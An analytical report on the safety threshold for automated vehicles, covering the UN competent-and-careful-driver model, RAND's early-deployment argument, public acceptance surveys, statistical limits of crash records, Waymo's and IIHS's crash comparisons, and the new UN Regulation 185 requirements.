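Regulators can't test the competent and careful driver directly, so they need a substitute. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, uses a simple model of how a driver reacts and brakes.

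When another car cuts in ahead, the model driver notices once that car has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared. The automated system must avoid any crash that this driver would have avoided, and the regulation classes other crashes as unpreventable.

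The next table applies the model to a car travelling at 90 km/h when another cuts in at a steady 54 km/h. The right-hand column shows a hypothetical system that brakes the same way but starts after 0.5 seconds instead of 1.15. Impact speeds are the difference in speed between the two cars.

| Gap when the cut-in becomes noticeable | Model driver | Quicker system |
|---|---|---|
| 25 metres | No collision | No collision |
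| 15 metres | Hits at 33 km/h | No collision |
| 10 metres | Hits at 36 km/h | Hits at 30 km/h |

At 15 metres, a system that reacts as slowly as the model driver would crash and still pass, even though the quicker system would avoid the crash. The model is a minimum, and a regulator who treated it as a target would waste a computer's main advantage, which is speed.

A reaction model also begins when the danger appears, so it cannot show whether a careful driver would already have slowed down. Waymo's comparison after the Santa Monica collision had the same limitation. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman calls Waymo's model simplistic for this reason and wants comparisons to include how well the car adjusted to the risk beforehand. A later amendment to Regulation 157 added a second model, in which the driver starts to slow gently before the situation becomes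 critical, but this model also covers only motorway traffic.

The new UN rules apply to far more than motorways, and no single model could cover every street. A proposed text for their guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, therefore lets manufacturers choose their method, but they must explain how they define the competent and careful driver and allow for national differences. They may model a reference driver, compare the vehicle's behaviour with such a driver's, or combine methods, and no method is presumed better. Manufacturers that use data on real drivers must select and interpret it appropriately.

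The trade body techUK supports this flexibility, arguing that no single metric works for every vehicle in every ODD. The risk is that each company will choose the method its vehicle passes most easily. Whether that happens depends on how hard the approval authorities question the companies' explanations.

Some authorities are developing behavioural tests. According to *Automated vehicles*, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. British officials have adapted the framework their examiners use to assess learners. The draft British principles cover behaviours such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic law and adapting to the weather.

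The British government considered and rejected a numerical safety target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The first deployments will be too small to show whether a vehicle has met such a target. Crash rates vary by type of road, and some police forces' collision records are unreliable. The government also has to decide before a vehicle is on the road, while crash figures arrive afterwards. These are good reasons not to make authorisation depend on a number, but they also mean that the government will authorise vehicles on the assumption that careful behaviour leads to fewer casualties, and will find out later whether that assumption was right.

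### The case for starting early

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, made the best-known argument for a low threshold in 2017. In *The Enemy of Good*, they compared allowing the sale of automated vehicles once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of their scenarios for the United States.

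| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| About 90% safer | By 2035 | From the start |
| Share of miles reaches 80% | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The researchers modeled 500 such futures, varying how fast people bought the cars, how fast the cars improved, how much people drove and how safe ordinary cars became. Early introduction saved more lives in most of them in the short term. In the long term, waiting never saved more lives than early introduction, and at worst it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

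With 40,000 deaths a year and a tenth of all miles automated, cars that are 10% safer prevent about 400 deaths a year. Once 80% of miles are automated and the cars are 90% safer, they prevent 28,800. Nearly all the benefit comes from that later stage, so the case for early sales depends on their bringing that stage sooner.

Kalra and Groves expected this because the software learns from driving and a large fleet drives more. But the gain is smaller if the remaining problems come from many rare, unrelated situations. A company can also gather experience through a limited taxi service, as Waymo has, without first selling millions of cars that are barely better than human drivers.

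Early introduction could also delay the later stage by provoking a public backlash. A one-year delay would result in as many additional deaths as the early advantage, at 400 lives a year, would prevent in 72 years. Kalra acknowledged that a backlash could bring the industry to a halt with "potentially the greatest loss of life over time", and thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. People who cite the report for the 10% figure tend to omit these caveats.

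The policy also requires knowing that a car is 10% safer, and RAND admitted that there was no accepted way to find out. Koopman and Widen give the American rate as about one death per 74 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have to drive roughly 20 billion miles before its death rate could reliably show a 10% improvement. A fleet that drives two million miles a week would need about 190 years. A regulator who tried to apply the 10% rule at launch might therefore approve a car that was 10% worse.

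RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, an automated vehicle developer, and stated that neither he nor his employers had influenced the report. Readers can inspect the model's main assumptions, which matter more to the result than who made them.

### What the public asks for

Many people want far more than a 10% improvement. In 2018, Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu published a survey of 499 residents of Tianjin, China. Half rated how readily they would accept various death rates from human-driven vehicles, and the other half did the same for self-driving vehicles. The Society for Risk Analysis reported in *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018) that the answers implied self-driving vehicles should be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones.

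Liu and colleagues treated this as the level people would tolerate. They proposed that people would broadly accept a risk a hundred times lower than the world's current rate of road deaths, which would make cars nearly as safe as trains and airliners. The risk that half the respondents accepted was lower still, about one death a year per two million people. In the United States that would mean about 170 road deaths a year instead of 40,000. People find such small probabilities hard to judge, and the respondents were a convenience sample from one city, so the factor of four to five is better evidence of a general attitude than of a precise limit.

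Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, investigated why people want self-driving cars to be so safe. In their first study, 873 Americans stated how safe a self-driving taxi would have to be before they would ride in it, and another 872 answered the same question about a taxi with a human driver. Only 11% of the first group would accept a self-driving taxi that was 10% safer than the average driver, the level at which Kalra and Groves considered putting the cars on sale.

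Both groups also estimated what share of accidents would be prevented if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%. Those who rated their own driving more highly demanded a safer car. In a second study, 896 people ranked their own driving instead, and the median respondent claimed to drive more safely than 76% of Americans.

Most of these people probably overestimated how safely they drive, since only half of drivers can be safer than the median driver. But most drivers can have a crash rate below the mean, because a few very bad drivers raise it. If 10% of drivers caused half of all crashes, the other 90% would crash at about 56% of the mean rate. A car that crashed 10% less often than the mean would then crash about 60% more often than those drivers. A sober, attentive driver has a good reason to refuse such a car, even if replacing every driver with it would save lives.

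Overconfidence does not fully explain why people demand more safety from automated cars than from human drivers. Shariff and colleagues found that people demanded more safety from a self-driving taxi than from a human taxi driver, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In a third study, of 1,925 people, the researchers told half of the participants that most people overrate themselves. This lowered their ranking of their own driving from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They then accepted less safe human drivers but demanded as much safety as before from the automated car. If overconfidence were the main cause, correcting it should have lowered both demands.

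Betrayal may be part of the reason, because people react especially badly when something meant to protect them does harm. Shariff and colleagues cite an experiment in which people chose a vaccine with a 2% chance of failing over one with a 1% chance of failing and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. A company that advertises its cars as lifesavers may provoke the same reaction when one kills somebody.

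All these answers concern hypothetical cars. Newer work has similar findings but does not exactly replicate the earlier studies. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2020 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which matching human safety was far from enough for acceptance. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports the results of a December 2024 survey in which the British consultancy DG Cities asked a representative sample of 1,000 people whether they would use an automated vehicle.

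| Compared with a competent and careful driver, the vehicle is | Would use it |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

These people were less demanding than the Americans Shariff and colleagues surveyed. More than half would use a vehicle that was only slightly safer than a careful driver. The wording may explain much of the difference, since "slightly safer" sounds better than "10%" on a scale that runs to 100%. Even so, most people would not use a vehicle that only just met the British and UN standard.

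Explaining the "careful and competent" standard seems to make people more willing to accept it. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) drew on workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Many found the phrase vague, and one called it "quite woolly", but participants generally accepted the standard once they understood that it was higher than that of an average driver.

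However, the organisers had presented it as a "golden standard", and their report equates it with the very best drivers. The government's draft principles describe a more ordinary driver, who is unimpaired, is not distracted and follows the rules. Many people drive this way on a normal day. Some of the public's support may therefore be for a stricter standard than the one vehicles will have to meet.

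### What an average can hide

Koopman and Widen regard positive risk balance as necessary but not sufficient. Their first objection is that a new robotaxi with automatic emergency braking, driving slowly in good weather, is not comparable with an average human in a 12-year-old car on an icy country road. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest. A vehicle that kept to the safest roads could appear to reach the Tianjin respondents' factor of four to five without driving any better than a person.

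A car's other safety equipment can also hide the harm done by poor automated driving, an effect Koopman and Widen call a risk subsidy. Suppose old cars have 100 crashes over some distance and automatic emergency braking cuts this to 80. A company then adds automated driving, which raises the figure to 90. It can truthfully advertise 10% fewer crashes than old cars, although its customers would be safer with the automation off. Something similar may have happened with driver-assistance systems. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis by Noah Goodall, which estimated that early users of one such feature crashed 11% more often with it on than off, though still much less often than the average American vehicle.

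Vehicles that are safer than human drivers overall can still put some people at greater risk. Koopman imagines robotaxis whose passengers never die but which triple the number of pedestrians killed. Total American road deaths would fall from about 40,000 to about 22,600, but all the dead would be people outside the cars, many of them too poor to ride in one. A 2020 European Commission ethics report recommends that no category of road user face a greater risk than before, which would rule out such robotaxis.

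In Koopman's most extreme thought experiment, every car in America becomes autonomous overnight. Deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000 a year, but each victim is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Koopman stresses that this will not happen, and uses it to show that a vehicle can have an excellent risk balance and still be unacceptable to nearly everyone.

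Part of the horror comes from how the cars drive. A person who ran a red light and killed a child could not use a better-than-average crash record as a defence. Koopman and Widen want the same rule for computer drivers, and Koopman proposes that an automated vehicle should do nothing that could make a human driver lose their licence.

A defender of positive risk balance can reasonably reply that returning to human drivers would kill 30,000 more people a year, and that their deaths would matter no less for being unremarkable. Keeping those people alive is no less important than protecting schoolchildren, even though it is harder to write a headline about.

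Both sides can be right about this case, because the cars can be fixed instead of being scrapped or left as they are. If all 10,000 deaths have the same cause, engineers know what to fix, and the cars can stay out of school zones until they have fixed it. Concentrated harm can usually be prevented at reasonable cost. The cars would therefore fail the ALARP test, which requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", whether or not a child's death is worse than an adult's.

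The choice is harder when no such fix exists. If the cyclist problem in the earlier example were unsolvable and the vehicle could not avoid streets with cyclists, rejecting the vehicle would save 50 cyclists a year but fail to save 550 other people. Koopman would reject it, or at least wait. Koopman proposes a set of minimum requirements, and a company cannot make up for failing one by doing well on another. They include positive risk balance, defensive driving, obedience to road rules, no known safety defects and no substantial increase in risk to any identifiable group. Once a vehicle meets them all, there is no reason to wait for perfection.

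Each requirement can identify risks that the others miss. If every car in a city drove like an average 18-year-old, the roads would be more dangerous, but a regulator looking for unreasonable risk might find no specific defect to recall. Checking for positive risk balance would reveal the added danger. Koopman also wants to count deaths per person, not just per mile. If cars became 20% safer per mile but cheap rides led people to travel 30% further, deaths would rise by 4%. That calculation leaves out the value of the extra journeys to the people who made them.

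However, each added requirement could keep a lifesaving vehicle off the road. Someone also has to decide what counts as a substantial increase and how finely to divide the groups. With enough small groups, almost any change in traffic will make at least one of them slightly worse off.

### How large a margin?

Engineers who are unsure how strong a bridge needs to be make it stronger than their calculations require. The same reasoning supports designing automated vehicles to be 10 or even 100 times safer than human drivers. If a company aims for 100, its vehicles could easily turn out only 10 times safer, because its predictions may be too optimistic and the vehicles may meet more dangerous conditions than it expected. That margin would still satisfy people who overrate their own driving and leave room for an unlucky early crash. With a margin that large, the choice of roads or age groups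 for the human baseline would also matter less.

This argument concerns what to aim for and doesn't require anyone to prove a hundredfold improvement before launch. Software also makes the aim harder to achieve, because doubling the amount of code may just double the number of faults, whereas doubling the steel in a structure roughly doubles the load it can hold.

Requiring a large safety margin leads to more deaths if it causes delay. Suppose cars that are twice as safe as human drivers could cover a tenth of American miles now, preventing 2,000 deaths a year, and that cars ten times as safe could do so in five years, preventing 3,600. Waiting for the safer cars would result in 10,000 more deaths over those five years. If the first cars never improved, the safer ones would take a little over six years to offset those deaths. If the first cars improved just as quickly while on the road, waiting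 would never offset them. The British government similarly argues against requiring more than careful and competent driving because a higher standard could delay vehicles that are expected to save lives.

A car that is ten times as safe as a human driver is also much easier to recognise as safer. About 220 million miles without a death would be good evidence that a fleet's death rate was below that of human drivers, and a fleet driving two million miles a week would cover that distance in about two years.

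## Does the crash record show that the threshold is met?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Other American operators do not publish their driverless mileage, so most of what crash records can show about driverless cars concerns Waymo. The rarer a type of harm is, the less the records can show about it.

### How many miles a clean record needs

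Suppose a car has a chance *r* of being in a fatal crash in any given mile. Its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which for a very small *r* is almost exactly e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3, so:

n ≈ 3 / r

If *r* is the human rate, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would cover this distance without a death only one time in 20. A fleet that does so is therefore probably safer than human drivers, at what statisticians call the 95% confidence level.

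*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, used the American rate for 2013 of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives a distance of 275 million miles. Driving that far would take 100 cars 12.5 years, running day and night at 25 mph. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, which gives 272 million miles. For the first quarter of 2026, NHTSA projects a rate of 0.99, which would raise the distance to 303 million miles. Koopman and Widen's higher death rate gives about 220 million miles.

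Injuries are far more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes far fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough, which is about the distance Waymo's fleet now drives in a week.

No large fleet has a perfect record, and small improvements over human drivers are very hard to detect. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would need to drive about 5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of proving it, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. Large improvements can be detected after far fewer miles.

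### Waymo's figures

Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers covering the same distance in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below follow from the differences and percentages the company published in September 2026.

| Crashes in which | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone was injured | About 1,024 | About 183 | −82% |
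| An airbag went off in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | −82% |
| Anyone was seriously injured or killed | About 58 | About 3 | −95% |

These totals include people outside the car and crashes that other drivers caused. Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 86% fewer that injured cyclists and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists. These figures show no sign of the problem Koopman warns about, in which a good average hides greater danger to one group.

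Junctions account for the largest share of the improvement, with 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. The percentage improvement is smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. These now make up nearly half of Waymo's total, and in most of them the other driver probably hit the Waymo car. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, including 24 at a stop sign or red light.

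Waymo (2026) announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. The 841 is the difference between the first two numbers in the table's top row, so it is an estimate of crashes that didn't happen and is only as accurate as the human benchmark.

### How the benchmark works

Waymo must report to NHTSA many minor collisions that a human driver would not report to anyone. In 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. Comparing all its reported collisions with police records would make Waymo's cars look very unsafe, so the company compares only the more serious outcomes.

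The human crash rate used for comparison starts with police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo limits the data to passenger vehicles on surface streets, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile.

The benchmark counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi fleet's record also counts vehicles, since it includes every crash its cars are in. Counting this way raises the national human rate from 1.9 crashes per million miles to 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so using the lower number makes robotaxis look almost twice as bad as they are.

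Finally, Waymo corrects for crashes that were not reported to police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the recorded injury-crash rate for human drivers by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries.

Waymo has dropped two weaker comparisons with human drivers. In June 2025, it stopped displaying police-reported crashes because California's records miss many crashes that only damage property. NHTSA relaxed its reporting rules for minor crashes the same month. According to Waymo (2025), a crash with damage below $1,000 must now be reported if the automated car hit another vehicle or was the only one involved, but not if someone else hit it. No data on human drivers follow that rule, so Waymo also stopped comparing property damage.

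### What 271 million miles can show about deaths

Waymo does not list fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. The bottom row of the table, which includes them, has about three crashes, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. Other crashes could be missing from that row, since Waymo leaves a case as "unknown" until it gets the police report.

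Each fatal crash increases the distance a fleet must drive to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below 1.10 per 100 million miles.

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million |
| 1 | 431 million |
| 2 | 572 million |
| 3 | 705 million |

If none of the three crashes killed anyone, Waymo has almost exactly reached the minimum. If each killed one person, Waymo's rate is 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, the same as the national rate. We therefore can't tell from deaths alone whether Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers or no safer. The national rate is also a rough comparison, because it includes freeways and country roads and counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash.

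Serious injuries are a much better guide for now. Three crashes were observed where 58 were expected, so allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Serious injuries and deaths result from the same violent collisions, so deaths have probably fallen too. Waymo also simulated its software in past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But Waymo ran the simulation itself, so I don't think a regulator should rely on it heavily.

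### The insurers' count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety did its own comparison, covering 2021 to 2024, which it describes in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not really crashes or that happened off public roads or with the automation switched off. They then read the companies' accounts of the remaining 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed, but not if somebody complained of pain and then left the scene.

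Only 22% of the crashes passed this test. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of them in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, and their rate of single-vehicle crashes was 85% lower. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) also reports that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. If Waymo's cars braked so abruptly that they provoked collisions, they should have been rear-ended more often than human drivers.

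To account for unreported crashes, Waymo scales up the human injury figures, while IIHS reduces the robotaxi figures to what people would report. Their results for injuries are nearly the same, 82% and 81%. The agreement is reassuring, but both analyses use Waymo's crash reports and mileage, so an error in either set of data would affect both results.

The two disagree most about individual cities.

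| City | IIHS: police-reportable crashes | Waymo: injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −76% | −71% |
| San Francisco | −35% | −90% |
| Los Angeles | −71% | −65% |
| Austin | +4% | −84% |

The Austin results are easier to explain. Waymo began limited service there only in 2024, so a few crashes could determine the IIHS figure. Waymo's figure is based on 21 million miles.

San Francisco is harder to explain. Streetsblog's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may be responsible. If San Francisco's police record few minor crashes, human drivers there look safer than they are. But Los Angeles, also in California, shows no such effect, so reporting would have to be worse in San Francisco. Waymo's weighting towards dense districts probably also raises its human benchmark in San Francisco.

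The IIHS result also depends on judgement. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to apply a similar test and classed 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for IIHS. If the same difference applied to Waymo's 64 crashes, the 68% reduction would shrink to about 60%. Jang also found that operators' accounts often omit facts recorded elsewhere in the same report. The model classed 18% of crashes in which an airbag went off as not reportable because the operator's account didn't mention the airbag.

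### Would a fairer comparison change the answer?

Waymo's cars are newer than most, and newer cars crash less regardless of who drives them. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used insurance claims over 25.3 million miles to test whether this explains Waymo's safety record. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models with modern safety equipment. Vehicle age therefore explains very little of the difference. The claims are also a partial check on Waymo's crash reports, because other people file them.

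Time of day probably biases the comparison against Waymo. Late-night driving is more dangerous, and Waymo says its fleet drives about four times the human share of overnight miles, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. The benchmark can't adjust for this because the human mileage data are annual averages.

None of the five cities gets much snow, so the comparison includes little driving in it and is weak evidence of how safe Waymo would be in a Minneapolis winter. Waymo can also suspend service in a storm or flood while people keep driving, which may make its crash record look slightly better by comparison.

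Similarly, the freeway exclusion leaves the record without data on the roads where speeds are highest and where Waymo's cars drove into construction zones in 2026. It does not bias the comparison on city streets.

A more serious objection is that many of the cars are empty, and an empty car has no occupants to injure. Jang found nobody aboard in 52% of driverless crashes. In a sample of 167 more serious crashes, someone was injured in 44% of those with a passenger aboard but only 14% of those without. The figure for human-driven crashes was 66%, and empty cars explained about 42% of the gap in injury rates between human-driven and automated crashes. Waymo's best reply is that crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82%, since airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

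The next table shows how much Waymo's injury result depends on the disputed choices. The third change is rough because it uses Jang's sample to estimate how many more crashes would have caused injuries if every car had carried a passenger.

| Change to the comparison | Fewer injury crashes |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Remove the correction for unreported human crashes | 74% |
| Leave out San Francisco | 73% |
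| Treat every Waymo car as occupied | 72% |
| Make all three changes | 38% |

The last row is harsher on Waymo than the evidence justifies, because it doesn't correct for the many injury crashes that police miss and it leaves out San Francisco, whose crashes should count. Even in that row, Waymo does better than human drivers. The record is good evidence of a positive risk balance for injuries on city streets in these places.

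Matching a competent and careful driver is a higher standard than matching the average driver, which Streetsblog complains is too low a standard. Nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate directly. Kalra and Paddock's figures allow a rough estimate. Alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. If those crashes disappeared, at least 46% would remain. If injuries follow the same pattern, careful drivers would have a little under half the average rate. Waymo's published rate is 18% of the average, so it would easily meet the higher standard on its own figures, but not with all three changes in the table.

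### Harm without a collision

Crash rates can miss serious harm, since a car may cause it without touching anything, for example by blocking an ambulance. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* that safety advocates complain Waymo's data are incomplete. The stoppages during San Francisco's blackout hardly affect a crash rate, and neither does driving past a stopped school bus unless the car hits a child.

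Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records omit untouched vehicles. One such crash happened in October 2025, after a routing error sent a Waymo car that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Understanding AI, the car stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 metres past an entrance ramp, on a stretch with no shoulder. Four vehicles got round it, but after more than two minutes an SUV trying to do the same hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

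The comparison would leave this crash out even if it had happened on a city street, because nothing touched the Waymo car. The rule also excludes such crashes for human drivers, but it favours whichever kind of driver causes more of them. That could well be an automated car that tends to stop in odd places when its software can't handle a situation. Waymo did report the crash to NHTSA, so researchers could count such cases separately.

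Robotaxis may also add traffic. Waymo argues on its page that total mileage would have to rise by more than 80% before its service caused a net increase in crashes. That figure looks wrong, because at 18% of the human injury rate, robotaxis that replaced car trips would have to drive more than five times as far before injury crashes increased. But when a robotaxi ride replaces a walk or a bus journey, the extra driving adds some risk from the first mile.

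### The record of a car and its helpers

A remote centre was available to assist the vehicles on every driverless mile in these figures. Waymo says remote assistance is part of the reason it has been able to grow safely. The crash record therefore reflects the software and the remote staff together, and can't show how safe the software would be alone.

Remote agents rarely have time to prevent a collision, so the software presumably does the quick braking and steering behind the good record. Agents may still prevent crashes indirectly by keeping a car out of a dangerous position when its software can't resolve a situation, though a wrong answer can also put the car in danger. Waymo could separate the agents' contribution from the software's by simulating what each car would have done without the agent's answer, as it did for its safety drivers in Phoenix. Outsiders can't do this while companies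 keep the number of interventions secret.

For a passenger, the combined record of the cars and their remote staff is what matters, as long as that combination stays the same. Waymo drove about 100 million of its 271 million miles in the first half of 2026, and its injury result stayed at 82% through that growth. If the fleet outgrew its remote staff, or a software update changed when cars send requests for help, the older miles would be weaker evidence of how safe the service is.

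### Tesla, Zoox and Baidu

IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles, but had no mileage for either. Without mileage, the crash counts show very little about how safe the vehicles are. Ten crashes in two million miles would be worse than the human rate of about four per million, while ten in ten million miles would be better than Waymo's rate. In a letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) asked the agency to require every operator to report its monthly mileage by location.

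Companies also fill in the crash reports differently. For a car with nobody aboard to drive it, Waymo enters "None" as the operator, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang shows that a researcher who selected only "None" for 2021 to 2024 would get 456 crashes, of which 455 were Waymo's. Tows are also an unreliable measure of severity, because companies collect their own cars even after minor damage. In Jang's full collection, only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, and only the other vehicle in 159.

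Because mileage data are missing, Jang compares the kinds of crash that human drivers and automated cars have. Among human drivers, a car in a rear-end crash is as likely to be the one behind as the one in front. Automated cars hit the vehicle ahead only about once for every eight times they were hit from behind. The ratio was similar when Waymo's cars were excluded, but so few crashes remained that it is very uncertain. This suggests that other companies' cars also seldom run into the vehicle ahead. But the ratio doesn't measure how often cars crash, so a fleet could do well on it even if other drivers hit its cars very often.

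Tesla's figures mostly cover driving supervised by a person, so they don't establish how safe the cars would be without supervision. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) gives about 1.5 million miles per minor collision with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), compared with 0.23 million for the average driver. That average includes many older cars without modern safety equipment, so Teslas driven manually would be a fairer comparison.

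Tesla's robotaxi service is too small to judge by its crash record. If its 19 or so active cars in Austin and Houston each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover about 700,000 miles in a year. At the human crash rate Waymo uses as its benchmark for Austin, human drivers would have about two injury crashes over that distance, so even a year without any would be weak evidence of the service's safety.

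Baidu's robotaxis in China fall outside NHTSA's reporting order, and neither IIHS nor Jang covers them. Comparing them with human drivers would require Baidu's mileage, its crashes under a matching definition, and a human benchmark for the same streets.

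## What do regulators now require of the vehicle and its overseers?

Most operators' crash records are too short or incomplete to show how safe their vehicles are, and a new company has none, so a regulator who has to decide before launch needs other evidence. On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. Both require the manufacturer to argue, with evidence, that its system is safe. They set a threshold for the vehicle but contain very little about the people who assist it remotely.

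### What a manufacturer has to show

The two instruments have the same technical requirements. An automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to *UN automated driving regulation*, a summary by the law firm Shoosmiths, it must also create no unreasonable risk for occupants or other road users. A vehicle that is safe on average but endangers cyclists could meet the first requirement and fail the second.

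UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describes what the manufacturer must do. The table applies each requirement to one hazard, a child hidden behind a parked car near a school.

| Requirement | What it involves | The hidden child |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Audited procedures for controlling risk over the system's whole life | A named team looks for such hazards and can delay a software release |
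| Safety case | A structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough | The company claims that the car slows enough outside schools, and gives its data |
| Testing | Simulation, track tests and trials on real roads | Engineers simulate thousands of hidden children and check some cases with a dummy on a track |
| In-service monitoring | Continuous monitoring after launch, with reports | The company looks for near misses outside schools and corrects its claim if necessary |

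The vehicle must also record safety-relevant data for the authorities.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained in March that the rules rely more on management, argument and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. This approach suits the many rare situations that vehicles can meet and stops a company from simply tuning its software to a known list of tests, but it depends heavily on the auditors' judgment.

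Auditors could overlook some of the requirements in Regulation 185. A British paper from September, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs (2026), found that some have no matching instructions for assessing them. It also found instructions for assessing things that the regulation does not require.

Monitoring works best if it finds danger before many people are hurt, so the European Commission has tested possible warning signs on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study of ordinary drivers. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the Commission could identify the crash about 88% of the time from the distance to the vehicle ahead and about 83% of the time from the time to collision, compared with 50% by guessing. Neither measure would detect a car that drives smoothly past a stopped school bus.

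End-to-end systems, which rely on a single learned model, are harder to fit into a safety case because engineers often can't explain a particular decision. Japan wants negotiators to list the problems before deciding whether such systems need their own requirements. The Netherlands proposes regulating AI through company procedures, which would avoid a new approval each time a model changes. Companies could then release repairs faster, but also faulty updates like the one Waymo blamed for its school-bus fault.

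### When the rules take effect

Global Technical Regulation 26 exists, but it does not bind any manufacturer by itself. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the 12 parties that voted for it, including China, the European Union, Japan, Britain and the United States. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. Each signatory should now start its national process for adopting all or part of the text, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A government that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing.

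Regulation 185 has more direct force, because it belongs to a treaty under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals, but it has not yet taken effect. The text is still a draft in the formal notice to the treaty parties, dated July 30, 2026 (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of that date, the regulation will take effect around January 30, 2027. Until then, no authority can grant an approval under it. UN News reported in June that the new rules would enter into force in about a month, but that was wrong for Regulation 185.

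A successful objection is unlikely, since the main car-making countries helped write the text. However, the United States does not belong to this treaty, so Regulation 185 will not apply there.

National traffic law still determines where an approved vehicle may drive without a driver. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the UN rules but called them a beginning, not "the definitive validation" of the technology (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*).

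### Remote help without a definition

The draft of Regulation 185 refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. Remote termination means disabling automated driving from a distance until somebody lifts the order, which a company might do after discovering a dangerous fault. The draft does not define remote assistance, which is much more common.

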